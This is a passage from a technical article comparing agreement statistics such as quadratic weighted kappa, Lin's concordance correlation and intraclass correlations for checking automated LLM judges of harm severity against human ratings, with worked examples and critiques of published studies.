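| Brennan-Prediger | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.13 |
| QWK | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.00 |

All four coefficients rank the judges in the same order, so the choice of coefficient matters little for picking the best judge here, but it matters a great deal for interpreting a single value. A judge that always answers 0 gets an AC of 0.60, although Yannakoudakis and Cummins themselves say a metric should penalise a system that always gives the most common score. Without a chance correction, Judge B gets 0.90 despite missing all of the worst responses. QWK penalises such judges more heavily, which is an advantage for harm scoring.

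Doewes and colleagues give a more lopsided example. Two raters score 1,000 essays and agree on more than 99% of them, but their QWK is only 0.488, which would fail the 0.70 test. Both raters give 995 of the essays a 9. On the other five, they agree only once, and three of the four disagreements are by two or three points. The low QWK fairly describes how well the raters pick out unusual essays, though there is a separate dispute over whether a coefficient should depend so heavily on how common such essays are.

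Doewes and colleagues add that kappa compares only two raters at a time. This is a minor problem when checking a judge, because a team can pool the human ratings and compare the judge with the pooled rating. *Rating the Raters* uses the median human rating for this. To measure agreement within its groups of human raters and models, it uses Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected coefficient that accepts any number of raters.

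### The number of levels

A QWK of 0.70 on a three-level scale doesn't represent the same performance as 0.70 on a ten-level scale. According to Yannakoudakis and Cummins, Brenner and Kliebsch (1996) found that QWK tends to increase with the number of levels, particularly between two and five, while linear weighted kappa increases only slightly. Yannakoudakis and Cummins found a similar pattern in exam scripts marked from 1 to 40. When they merged the marks step by step until only three levels were left, QWK fell more than any other coefficient they tested.

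Merging levels discards information. Two raters whose scores are close on a fine scale will either match exactly on a coarse one or, if a boundary falls between them, differ by a whole level. Quadratic weighted kappa penalizes that difference heavily when there are few levels.

Doewes and colleagues show how this can change a decision. They took essays with two human marks each and trained scoring models on either the higher mark, the mean or the sum. These are the results for two of their six essay questions:

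| | Higher mark | Mean | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1: QWK | 0.720 | 0.714 | 0.784 |
| Question 1: linear weights | 0.600 | 0.609 | 0.599 |
| Question 1: unweighted | 0.502 | 0.525 | 0.347 |
| Question 3: QWK | 0.682 | 0.675 | 0.702 |
| Question 3: linear weights | 0.596 | 0.589 | 0.543 |
| Question 3: unweighted | 0.519 | 0.515 | 0.324 |

On Question 3, the model passes the 0.70 test only if the human marks are summed. Summing gave the highest QWK on all six questions and the lowest unweighted kappa. Linearly weighted kappa was the least affected overall, so Doewes and colleagues suggest it as a remedy, with its own new pass mark.

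The gap between the two columns probably comes from rounding half-marks to whole ones, which the sum avoids, and perhaps from retraining the models. The larger numbers can't explain it, because the sum is twice the mean, and doubling every score multiplies both parts of the QWK formula by four, which leaves the coefficient unchanged. If so, the higher QWK is partly justified, because the finer scale keeps distinctions that the human graders made. But a pass mark set for one scale shouldn't be applied to another.

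More levels don't always mean a higher QWK, however. Suppose a team merges the invented scale into three levels: harmless (0), moderate (1 and 2) and severe (3 and 4).

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| QWK on five levels | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| QWK on three levels | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.90 |

Judge A follows the usual pattern because its small misses grow to half the scale when they cross a boundary between merged categories. Judge B's ten misses already spanned the whole scale, so merging makes them no larger relative to it, while people's scores at the top become less extreme. Judge B now ranks above Judge A. Brenner and Kliebsch's pattern is a good guide for judges that make many small errors, but not for judges that make a few very large ones.

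### A low kappa on nine levels

*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) grades the severity of errors that 21 open-weight language models make on 10,000 factual questions each. The scale has nine levels, from 0 (correct) to 4 (major fabrication) in half-point steps. Two judge models from a rotating pool scored each response. On the 60,568 records with both scores, kappa between the judges was 0.285 with linear weights and 0.374 with quadratic weights. Wang attributes these low values partly to the nine-level scale, which has lower chance agreement than the usual three or five levels.

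At the same observed agreement, lower chance agreement raises kappa. If two raters agree on 60% of items, kappa is 0.33 when chance agreement is 40% and 0.50 when it is 20%. Having more levels makes exact matches rarer, which often lowers unweighted kappa, as it did for the summed essay marks. But Wang's coefficients are weighted, and Brenner and Kliebsch found that weighted kappas tend to rise with the number of levels, especially quadratic ones. The judges also used the half-point levels less than the others, so the scale was coarser in practice than it looks.

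The agreement among Wang's human raters is further evidence against this explanation. Three experts scored 519 responses on the same nine levels, and the quadratic kappa between each pair was 0.65 or 0.66, so using nine levels evidently doesn't prevent much higher agreement.

This comparison doesn't prove that the judges were less consistent than the people. Wang drew the human sample from five bands of severity, so it probably contained far more serious errors than the judges' usual workload. In the judges' scores for an earlier set of 4,000 questions, no model had more than about a tenth of its responses at 2.5 or above. A wider spread of scores raises both QWK and correlation, even if the raters differ by the same amount on each response. If each pair of raters had equal means and variances, the human scores would need only 1.8 times the variance of the judges' scores to account for the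 whole gap between 0.374 and about 0.655. The fair test would be to calculate the judges' kappa on the same 519 responses.

Other causes of the judges' disagreement have better support. Some judges were more lenient on average than others, so the same response could get a different score depending on which two judges scored it. Wang also suggests that the judges disagreed about wordy, hedged answers. An expert checked 340 responses that the judges had scored as 2 and found that 33.5% deserved no more than 0.5. The overrated answers included correct ones hedged with caveats.

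Higher agreement between the judges would not have shown whether their scores were right. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports average QWKs of 0.34 to 0.70 between language-model judges, but only 0.18 to 0.53 between the same judges and the reference labels. In a pilot with 100 of Wang's responses, every response that an expert had scored at 2.5 or above also received a combined score in that range from the judges. However, only 18% of the responses that the judges scored that high had an expert score of 2.5 or above.

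## The case for interchangeable scores: Lin's concordance correlation

Suppose a team has published monthly harm figures based on human ratings and wants to replace the raters with an automated judge. The new figures will be comparable with the old ones only if the judge gives a 3 to a response that people would have scored 3.

On a plot of judge scores against human scores, the points should therefore fall on the line of equality, where the two scores are the same. A perfect Pearson correlation requires only that they fall on a rising straight line. Bland and Altman drew the same distinction when comparing two breathing meters.

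### Lin's coefficient and its two factors

The statistician Lawrence Lin proposed a coefficient for this purpose in *A concordance correlation coefficient to evaluate reproducibility* (1989). The concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) measures how closely the pairs of scores fall on the 45-degree line through the origin:

CCC = 2cov / [Vₕ + Vⱼ + (h̄ − j̄)²]

Here cov is the covariance of the human and judge scores, and the other symbols are again their variances and means. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and reaches 1 only if the two scores in every pair are identical. Judge A scores almost everything one level too high. Its scores have a covariance of 1.54 with the human scores, so its CCC is 3.08 / 3.98, or 0.774.

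CCC is also the product of Pearson's r and a bias factor. VSNi, the company behind the statistics program Genstat, gives the factor as

bias factor = 2 / (v + 1/v + u²)

where v is the ratio of the two standard deviations and u is the difference between the means, divided by the square root of the product of the standard deviations. The sum v + 1/v is never less than 2, so the factor is at most 1, and it equals 1 only if the judge's scores have the same mean and the same spread as the human ones. A positive CCC therefore can't exceed r.

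| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | 0.982 | 0.520 | 0.904 |
| Ratio of standard deviations, v | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Scaled offset, u | +0.72 | −0.34 | −0.17 |
| Bias factor | 0.788 | 0.918 | 0.956 |
| CCC | 0.774 | 0.477 | 0.864 |

The two factors need different fixes. According to *Statistical Tools for Measuring Agreement* (Lin, Hedayat and Wu, 2012), calibration can usually remove a systematic shift easily, while random error takes more work to reduce. Nearly all of Judge A's shortfall is in the bias factor, and most of that comes from its offset. Judge B, which scores the ten worst responses as harmless, has the opposite problem. Shifting and stretching its scores to match the human mean and spread would raise its CCC only to 0.520. A judge with an r of 0.774 and no bias would have the same CCC as Judge A, but calibration could not improve it, so it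 makes sense to report both factors along with their product.

A high CCC doesn't make scores interchangeable at every level. Judge C, which scores the ten worst responses as moderate, has the highest CCC of the three judges. A team that used Judge C's scores in place of the human scores would report no level 4 responses.

Penn State's *Concordance Correlation Coefficient for Measuring Agreement* presents CCC as a measure for continuous data that roughly follow a normal distribution. Severity ratings rarely fit that description. The formula still describes the sample correctly, but the usual confidence intervals may not be reliable. Lin based his intervals on the transformation Fisher used for correlations and checked the method with 5,000 simulated samples. For a small set of ratings with most responses at level 0, a bootstrap is safer, which means repeatedly drawing responses at random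 from the sample, with replacement, and recalculating the coefficient each time.

### Why CCC equals quadratic weighted kappa

The three CCCs in the table are the same as the judges' quadratic weighted kappas (QWKs). The short form of QWK is 1 − MSE / D, where MSE is the mean squared error and D is Vₕ + Vⱼ + (h̄ − j̄)², the denominator of Lin's formula. The rest of the proof takes three steps:

1. The mean squared error is the variance of the differences between judge and human, plus the square of their average difference.
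2. The variance of a difference is Vₕ + Vⱼ − 2cov, so MSE = Vₕ + Vⱼ − 2cov + (h̄ − j̄)², which is D − 2cov.
3. QWK is therefore 1 − (D − 2cov) / D = 2cov / D, which is CCC.

*Fiducial Confidence Intervals for Agreement Measures Among Raters* (2025) expresses Lin's coefficient in the kappa form from the start. The argument about agreement beyond chance and the argument about the line of equality lead to the same coefficient, so a team that reports both QWK and CCC for the same whole-number scores is reporting the same number twice.

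The identity holds only if the variances and covariance are calculated with a divisor of n, because the expected table in QWK, as Vaughn and Justice define it, has the same total as the observed one. Some programs divide by n − 1 instead. This slightly enlarges every term except the squared difference between the means, so an offset lowers the CCC a little less. Judge A's CCC rises from 0.774 to 0.775 on the 100 responses. On ten responses with the same mix of levels, it would rise to 0.790.

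The weights must also be quadratic, and the levels must be evenly spaced. If a team renumbers level 4 as 10, CCC uses the new number, while a program that calculates QWK from the positions of the levels gives the same result as before.

### Fractional scores

CCC is more convenient than QWK when scores aren't whole numbers. QWK is calculated from a confusion matrix, which has no column for a score of 2.33, while CCC needs only means, variances and a covariance. Fractional scores are common because teams often average scores from several judges or human raters.

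Rounding an averaged score can change the result. The average of Judges A, B and C is a third of a level too high on all responses up to level 3, and it is 2 on the ten worst responses. Its CCC is 0.825. Rounding to the nearest level removes the excess and leaves exactly Judge C's scores, which have a QWK of 0.864. Both values are correct, so the team should calculate the coefficient on whichever scores it will use.

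### Intraclass correlations with and without the offset

Both coefficients belong to the family of intraclass correlations (ICCs), which estimate how much of the variation in a set of scores comes from real differences between the items and how much comes from the raters. Fleiss and Cohen linked weighted kappa to this family in 1973, and *Analysis of the weighted kappa and its maximum with Markov moves* (2020) notes that quadratic weights make it possible to interpret weighted kappa as an ICC. Nickerson (1997) showed that CCC is nearly identical to an existing ICC.

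The members of the family differ in how they treat a rater who is stricter than the others throughout. Absolute-agreement ICCs count that strictness as error, and consistency ICCs ignore it. For one judge and one human reference, the consistency ICC of a single rating is

consistency ICC = 2cov / (Vₕ + Vⱼ)

The consistency ICC is Lin's formula without the squared difference between the means. When the scores are positively related, CCC is therefore at most the consistency ICC, which is at most r because Vₕ + Vⱼ is never less than twice the product of the two standard deviations. The last column of the table adds a judge whose score is always 2 plus half the human score.

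| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | 2 + 0.5h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | 0.982 | 0.520 | 0.904 | 1.000 |
| Consistency ICC | 0.972 | 0.503 | 0.876 | 0.800 |
| Absolute-agreement ICC | 0.776 | 0.480 | 0.865 | 0.446 |
| CCC | 0.774 | 0.477 | 0.864 | 0.443 |

The judge in the last column has both an offset and a compressed range. Pearson's r is unaffected by either, the consistency ICC penalises only the compression, and CCC penalises both. The absolute-agreement ICC differs from CCC only through small-sample corrections. Judge A ranks first on consistency but behind Judge C on absolute agreement, so readers can't tell which of the two ranks higher if a report gives "the ICC" without naming the form.

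Papers on automated judges often use the consistency form, labeled ICC3. *RubricsTree* (2026), which evaluates AI health assistants, reports that its method raised ICC3 with a panel of six experts from 0.291 to 0.876. The scores track the experts' much better, but ICC3 would still be 0.876 if the method scored every answer half a point higher. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Judge's Eyes*, report ICC3 alongside Kendall's tau and mean squared error. Mean squared error reflects the constant offsets that ICC3 ignores.

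Each form of the ICC also has a version for the average of several raters, which is higher. For two raters with a single-rating consistency ICC of R, the average-rating version is 2R / (1 + R), which raises Judge B from 0.50 to 0.67. That figure describes the reliability of the average of the judge's and the human's scores, so it is the wrong one for a team that wants the judge to replace the human.

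### A published ICC and CCC that don't fit together

The same algebra can check published results. In *Deep Research Agents Bring Deeper Harm*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) had a language model judge and human experts score 313 reports for harm on a continuous scale from 0 to 5. The judge's mean was 2.31 and the experts' was 2.12. The paper reports a Pearson correlation of 0.647, a consistency ICC of 0.98 and a CCC of 0.63. Chen and colleagues interpret the ICC as evidence that the judge and the experts ranked the reports almost identically, and attribute the lower CCC to "a small systematic offset".

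The offset can explain very little of the gap between the CCC and a perfect score. Dividing the CCC of 0.63 by the correlation of 0.647 gives a bias factor of about 0.97, so removing all the bias would raise the CCC only to 0.647. Weak correlation accounts for 0.35 of the 0.37 gap.

An ICC of 0.98 can't come from the same pairs of scores. The consistency ICC for a single rating can't exceed the Pearson correlation, which is 0.647 here, and the consistency ICC for the average of two raters can't exceed 0.79.

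A second check doesn't need the Pearson correlation. Dividing the two formulas gives

ICC / CCC = 1 + (h̄ − j̄)² / (Vₕ + Vⱼ)

If the judge's and experts' scores were equally spread, an ICC of 0.98 and a CCC of 0.63 would require their means to be 1.05 standard deviations apart. The actual gap is 0.19 points, so the standard deviation would have to be only 0.18 points on a five-point scale. For a second set of 100 reports, the ICC of 0.92 and CCC of 0.56 would require a similarly large gap of 1.13 standard deviations.

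The other figures for the 313 reports are consistent with each other. If both sets of scores have a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, the reported means and correlation give a CCC of 0.63. The ICC therefore probably comes from different data or a calculation mistake. With the same standard deviation, the judge's root mean squared error would be about 0.7 points, nearly four times the offset. Subtracting 0.19 from every score would therefore hardly help, and the team would do better to find out why the judge and the experts disagree about particular reports.

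### Human-model agreement on three grading scales

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used an absolute-agreement ICC to test whether a scale's range affects how well LLM judges match people. They preferred it to Pearson's r because r ignores shifts in calibration. Twelve graduate students and six language models scored the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items came from six benchmarks, including ToxiGen for toxic language, STS-B for the similarity of two sentences, and MT-Bench for answers to open-ended questions. Li and colleagues compared the students' average score for each item with the models' average.

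| Scale | All 150 items | ToxiGen | STS-B | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 0.862 | 0.905 | 0.517 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 0.832 | 0.878 | 0.570 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 0.834 | 0.928 | 0.470 |

The match was best on the 0 to 5 scale overall and for toxicity. Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change an ICC, and raters could use fractions on every scale, so the differences come from how the raters used the numbers. Mean absolute error, as a share of the range, was also lowest on the 0 to 5 scale, at 11.1%, compared with 12.2% for 0 to 10 and 11.5% for 0 to 100.

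These results modestly support choosing a short scale. The lead over the 0 to 100 scale is only 0.013, and the best scale was different for STS-B and MT-Bench. Each benchmark supplied only 25 items, and Fisher's transformation gives a rough 95% interval of 0.15 to 0.76 for the MT-Bench value of 0.517. The raters scored the same items on every scale, so the comparison between scales is more precise than that interval suggests. Li and colleagues also retested two of the models at four settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. The 0 to 5 scale was best or tied for best in six of the eight tests.

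The overall figure of 0.853 is for the average of six models' scores. On the same scale, the individual models' coefficients ranged from 0.596 for Mistral 7B to 0.816 for GPT-4o, so a team that plans to use one judge needs that judge's own coefficient.

### Concordance between two groups of patients

A high CCC in a paper on automated judging may measure something other than the judge's performance. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a language-model judge to grade 30 models on cases from two cancer centres. The researchers averaged each model's scores for each of the two groups of patients, then calculated the CCC between the two sets of 30 averages. The CCC was 0.961 for adherence to safety requirements, 0.948 for the quality of decisions, 0.923 for the use of evidence, 0.839 for assessing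 the patient's current state and 0.766 for avoiding unsupported claims.

CCC suits this purpose because the averages are fractional and a shift between centres would matter. The three models with the best decisions kept the same order in both groups, but each scored 2.7 to 4.4 points higher, out of 100, on the second. Such a shift lowers CCC but doesn't affect a rank correlation. The effect on CCC is small when the models' scores differ widely. If the scores had a standard deviation of 15 points in each group, a uniform shift of 4 points would lower CCC by about 3%.

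These values show that the models' results carried over from one group of patients to the other. They are not evidence that the judge grades as doctors do, since a judge that was too lenient in both groups would produce the same concordance. To test that, Zhang and colleagues had three clinical experts check the judge's verdicts on individual criteria. The judge agreed with the experts 80.1% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 84.0% of the time. Exact agreement suits these verdicts because categories such as "error" and "omission" have no natural order. CCC would suit the total scores built from those verdicts, which the researchers plotted against a line of perfect agreement.

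### Dependence on the sample

Atkinson and Nevill objected in 1997 that CCC, like an ordinary correlation, depends on how widely the items in the sample vary. Judge A scores each of the 60 responses that people put at level 0 or 1 exactly one level too high. Its CCC is 0.31 on those responses and 0.774 on all 100, although its errors on the 60 are no larger than on the full set.

In the grading-scale study, the models' average error on the 0 to 5 scale was smallest on MT-Bench, at 8.5% of the range, but the ICC was also lowest there, at 0.517. On STS-B the error was larger, at 10.2%, yet the ICC was higher, at 0.905.

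Lin and colleagues treat the range of the sample as part of what CCC measures. They describe agreement as closeness to the line of equality "over a desirable range", and classify CCC as a scaled statistic, meaning one that is relative to the variation between items. On this view, 0.31 is a fair result if Judge A will only have to separate harmless responses from mild ones, and 0.774 is fair if it will see the full mix, but the two values shouldn't be compared as if they came from the same test. This is a good defence when a team can sample from the material its judge will actually score, but it doesn't help a reader compare coefficients from two papers with different samples.

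Lin and colleagues also cover unscaled statistics, which don't depend on the variation between items. One is the coverage probability, the share of items on which two raters differ by no more than a chosen amount. If that amount is one level, the coverage probability is the same as agreement within one level. Another is the total deviation index, the distance within which the two raters' scores fall for a chosen share of the items.

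The American Statistical Association's *FDA discussion* contains a different objection, to the idea that CCC corrects for chance. Two observers are independent only if at least one of them gives readings unrelated to the true value, so it is unclear why independence should represent agreement by chance. The objection to the word "chance" is fair, and a team may prefer a baseline other than shuffled scores. The coefficient of individual agreement instead compares the disagreement between two raters with how much a rater disagrees with their own earlier scores. It depends less on the mix of items, but at least one rater has to score the same responses twice.

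## Are errors of the same distance equally bad?

Suppose people score a harmless joke 0 and instructions for a mass poisoning 4. One judge gives the joke a 1, and another gives the instructions a 3. Both judges are off by one level, so mean absolute error (MAE), quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) and Lin's concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) all count the two errors as the same size. Pearson's r is also calculated as if the levels were evenly spaced.

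MAE, QWK and CCC also penalize a score that is too low as much as one that is too high by the same amount. Judge B rates the ten worst responses as harmless. Swapping B's scores with the human scores would make B give ten harmless responses the top score instead, but all three metrics would stay the same.

### Severity as a pure order

In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) argue that severity ratings can be used only to order harms. People may agree that a financial loss is worse than a minor inconvenience and less bad than bodily harm, yet disagree on whether those two gaps are equal. Their method uses only an order to rank types of AI harm. For illustration, they ranked nine groups of people affected by AI incidents, from artists (rank 1) to the general public (rank 9), and computed an index for each type of harm from the groups it affected. They stress that giving the top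 group a 10 instead of a 9 would change nothing.

This is true, but only because the formula replaces the numbers with ranks. The index equals (average rank − ½) / 9, so every step between neighbouring ranks still counts equally. Moving an incident from rank 1 to rank 2 raises the index as much as moving one from rank 8 to rank 9, and a type of harm split evenly between ranks 1 and 9 gets the same index, 0.5, as one that falls entirely on rank 5. Vei and colleagues tested the index by swapping neighbouring groups in the order, and the ranking of harms barely changed. But the test varied only the order of the groups, not the distance between them.

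Any single number that summarizes distance has to weight the steps between severity levels. Exact agreement treats every miss as equally bad. Recall at one cut-off puts all the weight on one step, while MAE weights every step equally.

The order of the severity levels is enough to rank some judges. Judges B and C give identical scores except on the ten worst responses, which B scores as harmless and C as moderate, so C's errors are smaller however the levels are spaced. But order isn't enough to rank C against Judge A, which scores almost everything one level too high. That ranking depends on how bad 90 one-level errors are compared with ten larger ones at the top of the scale.

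### How spacing changes the ranking

The next table gives each judge's CCC under different sets of values for the five levels. Each level above 1 is worth twice the level below it in the second row, and three times in the third. In the last row, each gap between levels is half the size of the one before, which might suit a children's platform where the main concern is whether content is harmful at all.

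| Values of levels 0 to 4 | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| 0, 1, 3, 9, 27 | 0.77 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| 0, 8, 12, 14, 15 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.99 |

Judge C is best with even spacing, but doubling is enough to put A ahead. With shrinking steps, C is nearly perfect and A is last. The scores are the same in every row, so these reversals come entirely from the values assigned to the levels.

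If the values 0, 1, 3, 9 and 27 stand for amounts of harm, the mean absolute error (MAE) is 3.8 for A, 2.7 for B and 2.4 for C, so A is still last on MAE but first on CCC. CCC squares the gaps, so calling a level 4 response harmless counts 729 times as much as calling a level 1 response harmless. A team that has already given the top level a high value to reflect its harm may not want to square the gaps as well. Neither metric shows that A overstates total harm by 86% and C understates it by 55%.

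Sakai (2021), in *Evaluating Evaluation Measures for Ordinal Classification and Ordinal Quantification*, doesn't regard equal spacing as a practical problem, because anyone who dislikes the usual kappa weights can choose their own for each pair of levels. His data also suggest that spacing sometimes matters little. He used two versions of Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected coefficient, to rank systems that rated the sentiment of tweets on five levels. One version assumes equal steps, and the other bases the distance between two levels on how many ratings fall between them. The two versions ranked 12 systems from 2016 identically and 20 systems from 2017 almost identically (Kendall's tau = 0.989).

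This is good evidence that equal spacing did no damage in those competitions, but weaker evidence for harm scoring, because both versions of alpha use spacings that ignore the consequences of an error. Neither gives the top level many times the weight of the one below. Custom weights also help only if people use them.

### Three judges that missed the top level

Owiredu-Ashley's study of AI agents shows how much the usual metrics can hide at the top of a scale. Three language models each graded 188 episodes from plain-language accounts, using a scale from L0 (no harmful effect) to L6 (an escalating chain of completed actions). The table compares their grades with those of the rule-based reference program.

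| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 97% | 90% | 86% |
| QWK | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| MAE | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Signed bias | +0.01 | +0.20 | +0.30 |

All three judges did very well on all of these measures, but they scored every L6 episode as L4, so their recall at the most severe level was zero.

The sample contained only three such episodes. It consisted of 94 harmless episodes and all 94 harmful ones, of which 11 were at L3, 79 at L4, one at L5 and three at L6. Scoring three episodes two levels off adds 0.03 to the MAE. A judge that made no other mistakes would have a QWK of 0.99.

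Since 173 of the 188 episodes were at L0 or L4, a judge could score well without grading severity. One that rated every harmless episode L0 and every harmful episode L4 would have had an exact agreement of 92%, a QWK of 0.98 and an MAE of 0.10, better than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on all three metrics. The high coefficients therefore show mainly that the judges could tell attacks that did damage from those that didn't.

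The signed biases are also misleading about the top level, because the judges scored the worst episodes too low even though they scored too high on average. Owiredu-Ashley notes the overall tendency to score too high and considers it the safer direction for a safety tool. That is reasonable for the sample as a whole, where most errors came from scoring harmless or milder episodes as L4 or L2.

Three episodes are too few to show how often these judges would miss such chains elsewhere, since a recall of zero out of three is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true recall as high as 70%. The instructions may also have contributed, because the judges were told to score "the single worst outcome", while L6 describes a sequence of actions. Owiredu-Ashley's example of an L6 chain is sending data out and then deleting the sent record, but his table puts deleting an email at L3, below the L4 for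 sending one to an outsider. A judge could reasonably have concluded that the sequence didn't escalate. Whether the judges or the definition are at fault, the disagreement at the top level is total, and none of the four summary figures shows it.

### Weighting errors by severity

Medicine has had to score errors by severity for longer. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) tested AI systems' advice on 100 cases that primary care doctors had referred to specialists. For each case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions from 1 to 9. Failing to recommend an action rated 9 or recommending one rated 1 is a severe error. The same errors are moderate for actions rated 8 and 2, and mild for those rated 7 and 3.

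The main score is an F1 in which mild, moderate and severe actions have weights of 1, 8 and 24, so one severe action counts as much as three moderate ones or 24 mild ones. Recall is the weighted share of appropriate actions that the system recommended, and precision is the weighted share of recommended actions that the physicians rated appropriate.

Wu and colleagues chose these weights so that small changes to them would hardly affect the ranking of the AI systems, rather than deriving them from how much patients suffer. They tried a grid of possible weights and took the lowest ones for which the ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.95 with the rankings from neighbouring weights.

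This procedure usefully protects the ranking from an arbitrary choice of weights within that region, but it doesn't show that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one. Very heavy weights can also make the ranking stable by themselves, because once the severe actions dominate the score, raising their weight further changes little. Someone who thinks a severe error is only five times as bad would need to see the ranking under weights with that ratio.

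Severe ratings are noisy, and a weight of 24 magnifies the noise. Wu and colleagues therefore counted an action as severe only if all three physicians did, and otherwise moved it down a tier. This prevents one physician's severe rating from dominating the results, but it also lowers the weight of some actions that two of the three considered severe.

NOHARM's automated grader decides whether a system's answer covered each action on the list. On 1,410 such decisions, its linear weighted kappa with physicians was 0.80, slightly above the physicians' 0.78 with one another. This check did not use the severity weights, so overlooking a life-saving action lowers the kappa no more than overlooking a routine one. Weighting each decision by the severity of its action would bring the check closer to what the benchmark scores.

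### Taking the worst instead of adding up

*Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (Doshi, 2026) combines several ratings of one response without using weights. Three language models rated medical answers from 0 to 5 in six categories, such as dosage instructions and overconfident claims. An answer's overall risk is its highest rating in any category, because severity is "ordinal, not additive", so three remarks at level 1 do not add up to a 3.

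Taking the maximum requires only the order of the levels, but it gives the same result for an answer with one dangerous instruction as for an answer with four, so Doshi reports the number of risky categories separately. Other parts of the study assume equal steps between levels. The score in each category is the average of the three judges' ratings, and the study compares models by average risk, which ranged from 1.24 to 1.43. Using the median of the three ratings and reporting how many answers reached each level would have relied only on the order of the levels.

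Doshi's rubric also scores some chatbot errors as worse than others. Reassuring someone who has severe chest pain scores a 5, while sending someone with a mild symptom to the emergency room scores a 3, because a missed emergency does more harm than an unnecessary visit. But MAE would still penalize a judge equally for rating either error a 4, since both ratings are off by one point.

### Penalizing low scores more heavily

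A judge that scores severe harm too low may let it reach users, while one that scores mild responses too high wastes reviewers' time or blocks something useful. How much these errors differ in seriousness depends on the application. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) gives the example of syphilis testing, where missing a case is 10 to 100 times worse than treating a healthy person. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) considers language models that select studies for medical reviews, where missing a relevant study is worse than reading an irrelevant one. Its worked example gives each relevant study ten times the weight of an irrelevant one.

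The simplest way to apply this to severity scores is to multiply each level of under-scoring by a penalty. Judge A's errors are all too high and total 90 levels. Judge B's and Judge C's are all too low and total 40 and 20 levels, respectively. B is therefore worse than A if the penalty is above 2.25, and C is worse than A if it is above 4.5. A team may find it easier to decide whether its penalty is above or below 4.5 than to choose an exact value.

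The table shows the effect of a tenfold penalty. The last column is a judge that gives every response the top score.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Always 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2.70 |
| MAE, low scores × 10 | 0.90 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.70 |
| QWK | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| QWK, low scores × 10 | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

Judge A moves into first place on both metrics. But a heavy penalty can reward alarmism. On the penalized MAE, always answering 4 beats Judge B, and would also beat Judge C if the penalty were above 13.5. Weighted kappa avoids this problem because any judge that always gives the same score gets 0, whatever the weights. It can still reward a judge for raising doubtful scores, so a team should also check the number of false alarms.

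### Fixing the weights in advance

A penalty for low scores is one case of a custom weight matrix, which assigns a penalty to every combination of human level and judge level. The matrix can also penalize errors near the top more heavily, or penalize all errors that cross an important cut-off heavily and the rest lightly. It is the most flexible remedy, but also the easiest to abuse, because anyone who picks the weights after seeing the results can put A or C first.

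The obvious safeguard is to choose the weighting early and explain the choice. *LLM4SCREENLIT* recommends that researchers justify the weight in the study protocol. Ansari specified quadratic weights in the instructions for raters. That choice affected the interpretation as well as the number, because on a common verbal scale the quadratic value counts as "substantial" agreement and the unweighted value only as "moderate".

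A full matrix takes a lot of work to justify. A five-level scale has 20 possible errors, and since only the ratios between their weights matter, a team must defend 19 numbers. Assigning a value to each level instead, such as 0, 1, 3, 9 and 27, reduces this to three. A team can find these by asking how much worse it is to misplace a response at one cut-off than at another. In this example, the penalties at the four cut-offs are 1, 2, 6 and 18. A separate penalty for scoring too low adds a fourth number.

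Custom weights also make results harder to compare with other studies, and often lower the reported agreement. This problem has come up in emergency triage, where nurses grade how urgently patients need care. Mirhaghi (2015), in *Comment on Alquraini et al*, objects that weighted kappa penalizes disagreements by one category far too lightly. In *Evaluating implementation of the Emergency Severity Index in a Belgian hospital*, nurses gave the reference answer for 77.5% of written cases. Kappa was 0.72 without weights, 0.84 with linear weights, 0.92 with quadratic weights and 0.79 with weights designed for triage. An earlier comparison by van der Wulp and van Stel reports the same effect in its title, *Adjusting weighted kappa for severity of mistriage decreases reported reliability*.

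The quadratic figure isn't wrong, but it may not measure what an emergency department needs to know. If rating a patient one category too low means that the patient waits too long, a scheme that barely penalizes such errors will make the nurses look safer than they are. The same applies to a harm scale on which each level triggers a different response.

### Recall at each level

A team that can't agree on weights can report recall for each level. Recall is the share of responses people placed at a level that the judge also placed there. Judge A's recall is zero at levels 0 to 3 and 100% at level 4. Judges B and C have the reverse pattern. In the agent study, recall by level would have shown the failure at L6 immediately.

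Recall by level assumes no spacing between levels and needs no weights, but it treats all misses alike, so it can't distinguish judge B from judge C. Adding the judge's average or most common score at each human level does distinguish them, because B gives the ten worst responses a 0 and C gives them a 2. Anthropic used a coarser version of this idea to check its Bloom tool, comparing scores in low, medium and high bands.

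The other drawback of per-level recall is that it takes a lot of data. Judges B and C got none of ten level 4 responses right, which is still compatible with a true recall of up to about 31%. Estimating a recall near 50% to within ten percentage points takes roughly 100 responses, and a five-level scale needs that many at every level. Per-level recall also gives five numbers instead of one, so a team can't use it to rank judges unless one judge is better at every level or the team has decided which level matters most.

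### Distances from the data

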